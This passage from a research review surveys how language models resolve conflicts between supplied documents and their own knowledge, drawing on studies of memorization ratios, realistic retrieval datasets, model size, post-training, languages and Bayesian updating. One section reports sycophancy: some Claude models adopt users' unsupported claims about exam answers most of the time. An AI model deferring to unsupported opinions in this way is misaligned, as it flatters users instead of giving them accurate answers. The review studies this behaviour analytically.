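Search engines often return pages that disagree. Xie and colleagues imitated this by mixing passages supporting the model's prior answer with passages supporting the new one. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA.

| Passages for the prior answer | Passages for the new answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
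| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

When GPT-4 saw one passage supporting its original answer and two contradicting it, it kept that answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. The term seems too strong for ChatGPT, which slightly favored the new answer when each side had one passage. Even keeping the original answer more than half the time isn't necessarily a bias, because evenly matched evidence gives a reader little reason to change their mind. How sensible it is to keep an answer depends on how reliable the model's prior answers are, and GPT-4's were right only about half the time.

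A further test gives better evidence that ChatGPT is biased toward its prior answer. With one full passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT chose the new answer 56.7% of the time. When the researchers cut the passage for the new answer down to the answer alone, this fell to 18.8%. Cutting the passage for the prior answer in the same way made almost no difference, as ChatGPT chose that answer 43.9% of the time instead of 42.7%.

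The effect of how evidence is arranged can also be mistaken for a preference for one side. When given one passage for each side, Llama 2 7B mostly favored whichever it read last. Its memorization ratio was 33.3% when the passage for its prior answer came first and 82.8% when that passage came last. In random order the ratio was 58.4%, which by itself would suggest a mild attachment to prior answers. On StrategyQA, Xie and colleagues split the evidence that ChatGPT had relied on into separate facts, and in 38.2% of cases the model switched to the side whose evidence was still whole.

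### One conflict in five tasks

Most conflict tests give the model a question and a passage but do not account for whether the model should use the passage. *Task Matters* keeps the facts the same and changes the task. The figures here come from the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

One question is about the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. A model might first answer fishing, then be given a passage that mentions that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

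| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and other fields |
| Context only | Use only the passage | IT and other fields |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and use your own belief | Fishing |
| Combined | Use both the passage and your own knowledge | Both |
| Two passages | Reflect both passages, one for each answer | Both |

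Except in the copying task, the model chose from four options and could select more than one.

The researchers used plausible and implausible contradictions. The plausible ones came from existing datasets in which real sources disagree. GPT-4o created the implausible ones by rewriting passages to make them hard to believe. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is an alien dance party.

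The next table averages the published results for five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The context-only and memory-only rows show the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show F1 scores, which are out of 100 and give partial credit.

| Task | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 70 | 72 | 79 |
| Context only | 63 | 42 | 36 |
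| Memory only | 67 | 27 | 49 |
| Combined | 72 | 50 | 56 |
| Two passages | 71 | 53 | 59 |

Contradictions did not lower the model's score when it only had to copy a sentence. They lowered it by about 21 to 26 points when the model had to rely on the passage. When the model had to ignore the passage, a plausible contradiction lowered the score by 40 points and an implausible one by 18.

Qwen2.5-14B can seem stubborn or compliant, depending on the passage and the instruction. When the researchers told it to use only an implausible passage, it gave the passage's answer just 42% of the time. When they told it to ignore a plausible passage, it kept its own answer just 26% of the time.

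Newer models have the same difficulty. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. On the context-only task, it lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible. *Task Matters* describes this as the largest such loss of any model, but its results show that Qwen2.5-14B lost about 46 points.

The scoring partly explains the losses on the last two tasks. A model that names only one of two expected answers earns an F1 of 67. With plausible contradictions, none of the five open models gave exactly the expected pair more than 2.1% of the time on the combined task, or 10.2% with two passages. A model can therefore score 50 or 60 while almost never reporting both sides.

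The researchers also added a rationale to the plausible contradictions, explaining why the new answer was right. This raised the average on the context-only task from 42% to 50% and lowered it on the memory-only task from 27% to 13%. Repeating the passage to match the length of the version with the rationale also raised the context-only average, and it lowered the memory-only average by less. A developer who wants a model to follow a document could easily try this, but the model would then also follow a false document more often.

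Each model had its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo 2 7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so comparisons between models are rough. The researchers also varied the force of the instructions for two models. Mistral 7B's pattern stayed the same on the memory-only task but changed on the context-only task, although the researchers concluded that the pattern stayed the same overall. On the context-only task with a neutral instruction, Mistral 7B scored 57.5% when a plausible passage contradicted the model and 44.8% when the passage agreed, compared with 28.5% and 65.3% in the main experiment.

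### Evidence from real searches

All the contrary evidence in Xie and colleagues' main test and most of the implausible evidence in *Task Matters* was created for those tests. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) examined how well such tests represent what a search engine returns. They built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Its 1,329 claims come mostly from fact-checking sites. For each claim, they took a summary from the original site and extracts from up to four pages found by Google and Bing. Two people judged whether each piece of evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

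| | CounterFact | Xie and colleagues' dataset | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of evidence | 45 characters | 570 characters | 745 characters |
| Evidence repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| Evidence contains hedging words | 0.1% | 15% | 37% |
| Evidence is insufficient to decide | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The datasets differ most in the last row. Half of the evidence in DRUID doesn't settle the claim, while the other two datasets contain no such evidence. A model that follows every passage would do well on a template test but badly with a real search engine.

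Hagström and colleagues also describe knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved text, which overstates their own result. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting evidence in Xie and colleagues' dataset, and 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. Conflicts are less common across DRUID as a whole, making up at most 49% of the dataset, because only the 2,669 pairs whose evidence has a clear stance can produce one. Even this figure may not apply to ordinary searches, since fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute.

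### How ACU works

To measure how much a model used the evidence, Hagström and colleagues asked it whether each claim was true or false, with "None" as a third option, and compared the probabilities with and without the evidence. For each option, they calculated the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, using the same formula as CCU. Their score, accumulated context usage (ACU), combines the three changes:

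ACU = (d₁ × change in "True" + d₂ × change in "None" + d₃ × change in "False") / 3

Each d is 1 if the evidence should make that option more likely and −1 if less likely. ACU therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

In one example, the claim is that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth, and the evidence places them in Copenhagen.

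| Option | Without evidence | With evidence | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| True | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

The contributions add up to 1.53, so the ACU is 0.51. Most of it comes from "True" becoming less likely, although that option was already improbable. CCU has the same weakness with small probabilities.

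The published scores leave out the division by three, so some are above 1 even though the definition doesn't allow this. The figures below include the division.

| | CounterFact | Xie and colleagues' dataset | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supporting evidence | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refuting evidence | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 6.9B, supporting evidence | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
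| Pythia 6.9B, refuting evidence | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

On the two synthetic datasets, both models used supporting evidence more than refuting evidence, and sometimes moved away from refuting evidence. On DRUID, neither model moved away from refuting evidence on average, and Llama used refuting evidence more than supporting evidence. A researcher with only the synthetic results might have expected Llama to ignore corrections that it used on DRUID.

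Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets exaggerate how much models use context. For Llama, whether this is true depends on the prompt. These are its average scores over all kinds of evidence:

| Prompt | CounterFact | Xie and colleagues' dataset | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| With three worked examples | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| With no examples | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

DRUID has the lowest score without worked examples and the highest with them. The researchers chose the prompt with examples because it made models use the evidence most on a sample of DRUID, and this choice may have favored that dataset. For Llama, adding evidence to this prompt also changed the task from judging whether the claim was true to judging whether the evidence supported it. A model can correctly answer that a passage supports a claim without accepting the claim, so some of Llama's score may reflect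 reading comprehension.

### What template studies can still show

Hagström and colleagues also tested whether features of the evidence predicted ACU, including its length, reading difficulty and similarity to the claim, and whether it cited a source. On DRUID, the correlations were small. Similarity between claim and evidence, for example, predicted ACU well for supporting evidence in Xie and colleagues' dataset but poorly on DRUID. The type of website was a better predictor, as both models made more use of refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. Pages on these sites tend to be direct and to address the exact claim, so the effect may come from several features combined.

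This is a good reason not to use a template study to predict how a model will treat search results, but it doesn't refute what those studies found about their own sentences. When Du and colleagues added "definitely" to a statement and changed nothing else, they could attribute any difference to that word. Passages in DRUID differ in dozens of ways at once, so the same effect could be present but hard to detect.

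The way the researchers collected DRUID may also have weakened some correlations. They removed sentences that nearly repeated the claim and kept only the extracts that a program ranked most relevant. Most of the remaining evidence was therefore on topic without being a copy, and a feature that varies less usually shows weaker correlations. To find out whether similarity matters in realistic text, a researcher could rewrite retrieved passages to be closer to the claim or further from it without changing their meaning.

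### Long prompts

Lengthening a prompt can have opposite effects depending on whether it adds evidence or only irrelevant text. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting each of two answers, it tended to choose the answer with the longer passage. But when irrelevant text makes the prompt longer, models may return to their prior answers.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions each. They chose questions that each model always answered the same way without a passage, then supplied a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it. They then added irrelevant text, up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama.

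As the prompts got longer, both models became more likely to give their prior answer when the passage contradicted it, though they did so in only roughly 15% of answers or less. They were also better at giving the passage's answer when it agreed with what they had learned, and for Llama this gap grew to as much as 10 points.

Fu and colleagues interpret this as a growing reliance on parametric knowledge. But the models may have missed the contradicting passage more often, rather than become more resistant to it. A model that overlooks a passage in 120,000 tokens of text will answer from memory, and this only shows up as an error when the passage contradicts that memory. The researchers' next experiment fits this explanation. It used STRING, a technique that changes how a model tracks positions in a long text and helps it find information there. Models with STRING did better on questions where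 the context was right and their memory was wrong, and worse where the reverse was true.

A shorter prompt or a better search should help if the model missed the passage, but won't if it read the passage and rejected it. Asking the model to quote the relevant sentence before it answers would help developers tell which happened.

### What to report with a score

A context-following rate of 60% means little without four details about the test.

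A report should state who or what wrote the passages used as evidence, how believable and how long they are, and whether other passages support the prior answer. It should also give the share of new answers that are true, since accepting a correction and accepting a falsehood both count as following the context.

Studies should provide the exact wording of their instructions, including any worked examples. As the previous section described, results can change by up to 94 points depending on whether models are told to use the document or their own knowledge. Xie and colleagues write that their instruction guided models to answer from the evidence, but in a sample prompt from one of their checks, they ask for an answer based on "the given information and your knowledge". The first is the context-only task from *Task Matters* and the second is the combined task, which has different right answers.

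A multiple-choice format makes answers easy to count but limits the answers a model can give. On StrategyQA, with one passage on each side, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of exactly 50%, but it chose "Uncertain" 33.7% of the time. Without that option, the ratio might have been quite different.

Luo and colleagues also gave their five models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a document containing a false claim. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Neither response is an option when a model must choose between two answers. Across all five models, the share of responses that pointed out the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter as the documents became more plausible. The models themselves had rated plausibility, and experts might have rated it differently.

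Free-form answers need a judge, and when the judge is a model, its own knowledge can conflict with the answer it is told to treat as correct. In *Task Matters*, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil and sandpaper. A model repeated this advice, which matched the passage and the expected answer, "Yes". GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although it was told to compare the response with the expected answer and not to check facts.

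A report should state whether the evidence arrives with the question or after the model has answered. In the previous section's tests, DeepSeek V3 adopted far fewer false claims when they came in a second turn. Luo and colleagues used only single-turn tests, but they note that in a long task, or one shared between several models, an error accepted early can spread to later steps. To measure this spread, a researcher would have to plant one false claim at the start of a task and count how many later steps depend on it.

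## Differences between models and kinds of knowledge

Two models given the same question, instructions and false sentence can respond differently. In 2023, Yu and colleagues suggested that model size partly explains this. In their test of capital cities, larger GPT-2 and Pythia models gave the true capital more often, but the largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact.

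They tested models from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. For Qwen3 and Ministral 3, they tested both base models, which have only learned to continue text, and post-trained versions, which the developers trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. The 47,299 prompts about capitals pair each of 218 countries with every other country's capital. The other five relations have between 193 and 532 prompts each, from a dataset called ParaConflict.

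The researchers used both classification methods described earlier. They classified generated text for the results on size, relation and post-training, and compared the probabilities of the two answers for the results on wording. Both methods label the true answer "memorized", even if the model never learned it.

### Does size make models stubborn?

Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between parameter count and the share of memorized answers was +0.53, so larger models tended to give the true answer more often. But model families differ so much that size alone predicts this share poorly. The table shows how often models gave the true capital after reading a false one, averaged over the published results for ten equal groups of countries.

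| Models | About 3 to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion | 12 to 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64% | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen3, base | 21% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 12% | 29% | 1% |
| Ministral 3, base | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | 8% | 30% | 60% |

Among the largest models in the table, the share ranges from 1% to 89%. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, gave the true capital only 12% of the time.

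Larger models also have more correct answers to keep. With no false sentence in the prompt, accuracy over all six relations rose from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and from 28% to 64% for the Qwen3 base models. Capitals offer a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters already knew most of them. Among Pythia models of that size, the share of true capitals was 39% at 1.4 billion parameters, peaked at 2.8 billion and then fell. But the share for the Ministral 3 base models more than doubled, so knowledge can't fully explain the size trend.

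Another part of the explanation is that very small models copy from the context. Fouilhé and colleagues negated the false sentence, as in "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives a reader no reason to answer London. The smallest Pythia model preferred the city in the sentence 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the original version. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the negation cut the rate from 51% to 9%. The small model's high context-following rate therefore doesn't mean that it was using new information, since it repeated the city whether the sentence was affirmative or negative.

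The larger models' resistance was also easy to overcome. When the researchers stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it at least 85% of the time. A coherent passage had a similar effect across families. With a single sentence, the models gave the context's answer on 39% to 94% of prompts across all six relations. With a passage, 27 of the 31 models did so at least 90% of the time. In some families, then, larger models are more resistant to a single bare sentence, but this does not extend to evidence in general.

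Size had the opposite effect on a different task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how well nine open models put structured facts into words. Larger models were generally more faithful to the facts they received, and false facts lowered faithfulness by only about 1% of the scoring scale. The loss was three to four times larger when a second judge model graded the same texts. Rewording a fact is close to copying it, so a model can do it well even if it would not accept that fact as an answer to a question.

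### Kinds of fact

The relation mattered as much as the model did. These are averages over all 31 models:

| Relation | Memorized answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Country's official language | 58% | +0.43 |
| Country's capital | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's founder | 7% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |

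Closed-book recall explains some of these differences. Languages and capitals, the two relations that most of the models already knew, have the highest shares of memorized answers. They also have the weakest correlations with size, as one would expect if much of the size effect elsewhere comes from larger models knowing more.

How well the models knew the facts doesn't explain why they kept their answers about languages roughly twice as often as their answers about capitals, since they knew both well and the questions cover much the same countries. The reason may be that a country's name often hints at its language, as "France" does at "French", but gives less of a clue to its capital. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could do so by comparing countries whose names resemble their languages with those whose names don't.

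Subject area affects how often models adopt false answers, even when they know the correct ones. Luo and colleagues used 86 questions that each of their five models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models adopted false answers most often in psychology, where they also pointed out the conflict least often. Wrong answers may be easier to argue for in psychology than in economics or health.

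Models can also fail to use a passage for reasons other than preferring memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They kept the structure of each text and asked the same questions about both versions. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7 points on one type of question. When the models answered incorrectly about an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Treating every failure to give the passage's answer as a return to memory would therefore misclassify most of these errors.

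### Familiar countries

Yu and colleagues also found that models' answers depended on how often each country and city appears in Pythia's training text. Models gave the true capital more often for countries with more mentions. They were less likely to adopt a false capital that was common in the text, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. As model size increased, models began to keep the true capitals of the most frequently mentioned countries first, then those of less frequently mentioned ones.

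Fouilhé and colleagues instead used word frequencies from general web, news and Wikipedia text, because most developers don't release their training data. They looked for a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between how often a country was mentioned and its share of memorized answers. They also looked for a gap of at least five percentage points in that share between the tenth of countries mentioned least often and the tenth mentioned most often. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. For the largest Pythia model, the share rose from 11% for the countries mentioned least often to 75% for those mentioned most often.

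The correlation disappeared in Qwen3-14B (0.01) and Qwen3-32B (0.07). Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have firmly learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. Another possible explanation they give is that general word frequencies may not match those in Qwen3's training text well.

Qwen3-14B's result has a simpler explanation. The model gave the true capital only about 1% of the time, and with so few memorized answers, familiarity could make almost no difference. The base version of Qwen3-14B is better evidence because it gave the true capital 21% to 32% of the time in every group of countries and still showed no correlation (−0.02).

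The effect may also depend on the task. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that rules the model had seen more often in training were no harder to overturn with contrary evidence. The researchers set the model's prior knowledge, and the model made decisions over time instead of answering one question.

### Wording and filler

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and changed only the wording of the question. Qwen3-14B's preference for the true capital depended almost entirely on that wording:

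| Text after the false sentence | True capital preferred |
|---|---|
| Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | 0.0% |
| The capital of Poland is | 71.0% |
| Of course, the capital of Poland is | 95.0% |

This is the largest difference in the study. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, but its full results go up to 95. A question followed by "A:" may resemble a reading exercise, where the answer should come from the text, while "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows.

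Sensitivity to wording grew with size in Pythia, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, while GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points. A ranking of models by stubbornness can therefore reverse when the wording changes. Qwen3-14B looks like the most compliant model in the table of sizes with the question-and-answer wording, but one of the most stubborn with "Of course".

Irrelevant text had less predictable effects. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's context-following rate from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the false sentence, the rate was 41%. In other model families, irrelevant text between the sentence and the question raised the rate by up to 23 points in some models and lowered it by up to 39 in others. Fouilhé and colleagues have no explanation that covers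 all of these cases.

### Post-training

Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training did not consistently make models follow their prompts more closely, although following the user is one of its aims. Averaged over the six relations, post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and 5.0 points in Ministral 3 Reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral 3 Instruct.

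The effect of post-training varies widely between models and kinds of knowledge. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B. Official languages account for much of the average change in Qwen3, which would be −8.8 points without them.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three other base models with their instruction-trained versions. Each model received a false fact either as one sentence or as a short passage with supporting details. The table shows the context-following rates.

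| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: instruct | Passage: base | Passage: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction training made all three models much more resistant to a single sentence, but mostly not to a passage. Pandere and colleagues conclude that the training offers little protection against well-written misinformation. However, the comparison is flawed because only the passage prompts put a question and "Answer:" before the unfinished sentence that the model completes in both kinds of prompt. Wording mattered a lot in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, so this addition, rather than the evidence, may explain some of the difference between the two forms.

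Pandere and colleagues also studied the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Mostly the same heads influenced the choice before and after instruction training. Disabling the five heads that most promoted the context's answer lowered the base models' context-following rates by 31 to 83 points, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues had earlier made a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model give the context's answer 88% of the time by rescaling the output of one head. A model can therefore become more or less likely to follow the context without learning or forgetting any facts.

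Both studies used plain text without a chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, so neither shows how these models behave as chatbots. Fouilhé and colleagues left the template out so that base and post-trained models would receive identical prompts, which makes sense for that comparison. But *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* found that instruction-trained models became worse at using information from the user when the template was present. The ten-token limit also prevented the Reasoning models from working through the conflict before they answered.

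### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Comparing a base model only with its finished version can miss changes that happen during training. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked three 2023 models during instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. On tests with false contexts, Llama 2 7B's context-following rate rose from 30% to 60% early on and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Testing only the first and last versions would have shown a gain of about five points.

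Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. In one pair of examples, the first context says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the second says that Einstein did. The question in each asks which instrument the person played. Suppose the model initially gives "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.50 for Einstein. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability.

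1. At first, the loss is 3.0 for Emmy and 0.7 for Einstein. Questions like Emmy's have the most influence on the weights, and the model learns to read the context.
2. Once it does so, the probability for Emmy might be 0.95, with a loss of only 0.05. Questions like Einstein's now have relatively more influence.
3. The model can improve on those by relying on what it already knows, and this tendency carries over to questions where the context and its knowledge disagree.

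They prove that, in a simplified one-layer network and under certain assumptions about the data, the likelihood of the context's answer relative to the memorized one rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

Their experiments support this explanation. Removing all examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so the model was not just memorizing those facts. Keeping only examples with a context did not prevent it either. But when they removed the quarter of examples that the model could most easily answer without the context, the fall almost disappeared.

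Adding examples with false contexts was only a partial remedy. It increased how often answers followed the context for altered biographies but not for altered quotations, and accuracy on an ordinary reading test fell from 76% to 62%.

More recent work suggests that training examples also matter. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with contexts relied more on supplied information and less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports the same for several sizes of Qwen3. Training with more context improved accuracy when the test context was helpful, but generally reduced it when the context was missing or wrong. Differences in training examples might therefore explain why post-training moved Qwen3 and Ministral 3 Instruct in opposite directions.

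### Why commercial models gave way to one sentence

When given a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its answer at least 97% of the time. If larger models rely more on memory, the largest commercial models should be harder to persuade than this.

Lack of knowledge can't explain why the models followed the false sentences. Claude answered 52.0% of those questions correctly without context and followed the false sentence on 99.1% of all of them. It therefore gave up at least 98% of its correct answers, even if all the exceptions were questions it had answered correctly. The same calculation gives at least 97% for GPT-5.5 and at least 94% for Gemini. Some of those answers may have been less secure than a well-known capital, but the models followed the false sentence almost as often for famous subjects as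 for obscure ones.

Instruction-following is a better explanation. When Jeripity Venkata told the same three models to use their own knowledge, they rarely gave the false answer. They could evidently ignore the sentence, but they used it by default.

The design of the test probably matters as well. With the question-and-answer wording, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B preferred the false capital on 100% and 98% of prompts, much like the commercial models. With the "Of course" wording, they preferred it about 5% of the time. The commercial models might vary just as much, which researchers could easily test by asking them about the same capitals in several wordings. Until someone does, their compliance with one sentence is weak evidence against the size trend, which was measured with different facts and prompts.

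Luo and colleagues' results from November 2026 show that newer commercial models also differ from one another. When given a document containing arguments for a false answer, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All five models could answer the questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the differences.

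Models sometimes adopted a false answer even when they had detected the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out to the user and still adopted the false answer.

### Languages

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) compared six models in English, Spanish and Danish using a method called CoPE. They gave each model a set of facts about a topic and asked it to write about that topic. Software then split each response into single statements and checked which ones followed from the supplied facts. The score is the percentage that did.

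When the researchers swapped names in the supplied facts to make them false, the average score fell by about 6 points in English and Spanish, and 11 in Danish. The Spanish average includes a strange result for GPT-4o, whose score rose from 49 to 59 when the facts became false. Without GPT-4o, the falls are 6 points in English, 9 in Spanish and 11 in Danish.

These results come from only 20 topics, and part of the difference could come from the software. Tao and colleagues checked that the software worked equally well in all three languages, but the unsupported statements in that check came from unrelated topics, which makes them much easier to detect than a sentence in which one name has changed.

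The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3 235B, had the lowest English scores, at 50 and 55 with true facts. False facts lowered their scores by only about 3 points, compared with 11 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the low scores don't mean that these models were more likely to reject the context. Tao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' longer answers drifted away from the supplied facts.

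*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found a different pattern with short questions about false statements, such as that George Washington lives in India. Models failed to follow these statements more often in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, the languages in which they also recalled facts best. This fits the idea that stronger knowledge makes a model harder to persuade, but the Danish scores do not fit it if models know less in Danish than in English.

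The two tasks may measure different things, because a short question mostly tests which answer the model chooses, while a long response also depends on how well the model reads and writes the language. Weak language skills can lower a score even when the model isn't sticking to its prior answers. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, for example, all nine models performed worst in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, even though false facts made little difference overall.

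## How much a model should update

Most of the measures described so far capture only how readily a model changes its answers, not whether it changes the right ones. A model that updates correctly changes its answers more in response to good evidence than to bad.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared two Claude models by giving them exam questions along with a claim about the answer. It attributed the claim either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. The claim was false for the half of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly and true for the other half.

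| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the trustworthy source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 hardly distinguished a user's unsupported opinion from a textbook, and Sonnet 5 followed most unsupported opinions. Someone worried about flattery would still prefer Opus 5, while someone who wants corrections to take effect would prefer Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models follow trustworthy sources less, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). Lowering a model's context sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself make its updates more correct.

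### The argument for following the document

The usual case for high context sensitivity has three premises:

1. A model's training data ages, so some of what it learned is out of date.
2. The document in the prompt is newer than the training data.
3. The user wants the model to use the document.

The conclusion that the model should answer from the document also requires the unstated premise that the newer source is more likely to be right.

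Suppose the document falsely names London as the capital of Poland. Training data can be out of date, but Poland's capital hasn't changed. The document may well be newer than the training data, as planted misinformation often is, but that doesn't make it true. The user probably wants the model to use the document only because they expect it to help produce a correct answer. Following it defeats that purpose, unless they want a summary or a piece of fiction.

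The third premise fails when the user wants the model's own view. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for criticisms of a newspaper opinion article, where the criticisms require knowledge from outside the article. They may be out of date if the training data is old, which is a reason to mention the date of the data but not a reason to repeat the article. *Task Matters* found that models often fail to rely on their own knowledge even when the instructions require it.

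All three premises hold for a true report of a surprising event that happened after the model's training ended. Spain's win in the 2026 football final is a mild example. A model that rejects whatever conflicts with a firm memory will miss such news, and is more likely to miss it the more surprising the event is. To tell a true report from a false one, the model needs to consider when the fact could have changed and who is reporting it.

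Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By this standard, a model can reasonably believe a false report in a careful newspaper and doubt a true one in an anonymous post.

### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' theorem specifies how far evidence should change a probability. Suppose a company's head office is in either Manchester or Leeds, and a model gives Manchester a probability of 0.90 and Leeds 0.10. A web page then names Leeds. Pages like this one are four times as likely to name Leeds if the office is there as they are if it isn't.

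1. The prior odds for Manchester are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1.
2. The page favors Leeds by a factor of 4, called the likelihood ratio, so the odds become 9 to 4.
3. The new probability of Manchester is 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69.

The probability of Leeds has tripled to 0.31, but Manchester is still the top answer. An experimenter who counts changed answers would record no effect, even though the model updated correctly. A model that switched to Leeds would have updated too much, even if the office turned out to be there.

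The right response also depends on how sure the model was and how many sources agree:

| Probability of Manchester before | After one page naming Leeds | After two independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The last column applies only if the pages are independent. If the second page copied the first, it adds nothing.

The same calculation shows how a model can accept surprising news without believing everything. If the model gives a result a 1% chance, a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise that only to about 4%. But major newspapers almost never print the wrong winner of a World Cup final. If such a report is 1,000 times likelier to appear when the result is true than when it is false, it should raise the probability from 1% to 91%.

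How much a model should update also depends on the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, a source that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4. With four, if a mistaken source is equally likely to name each of the three wrong answers, the ratio is 0.80/(0.20/3), or 12.

### Do models follow Bayes' theorem?

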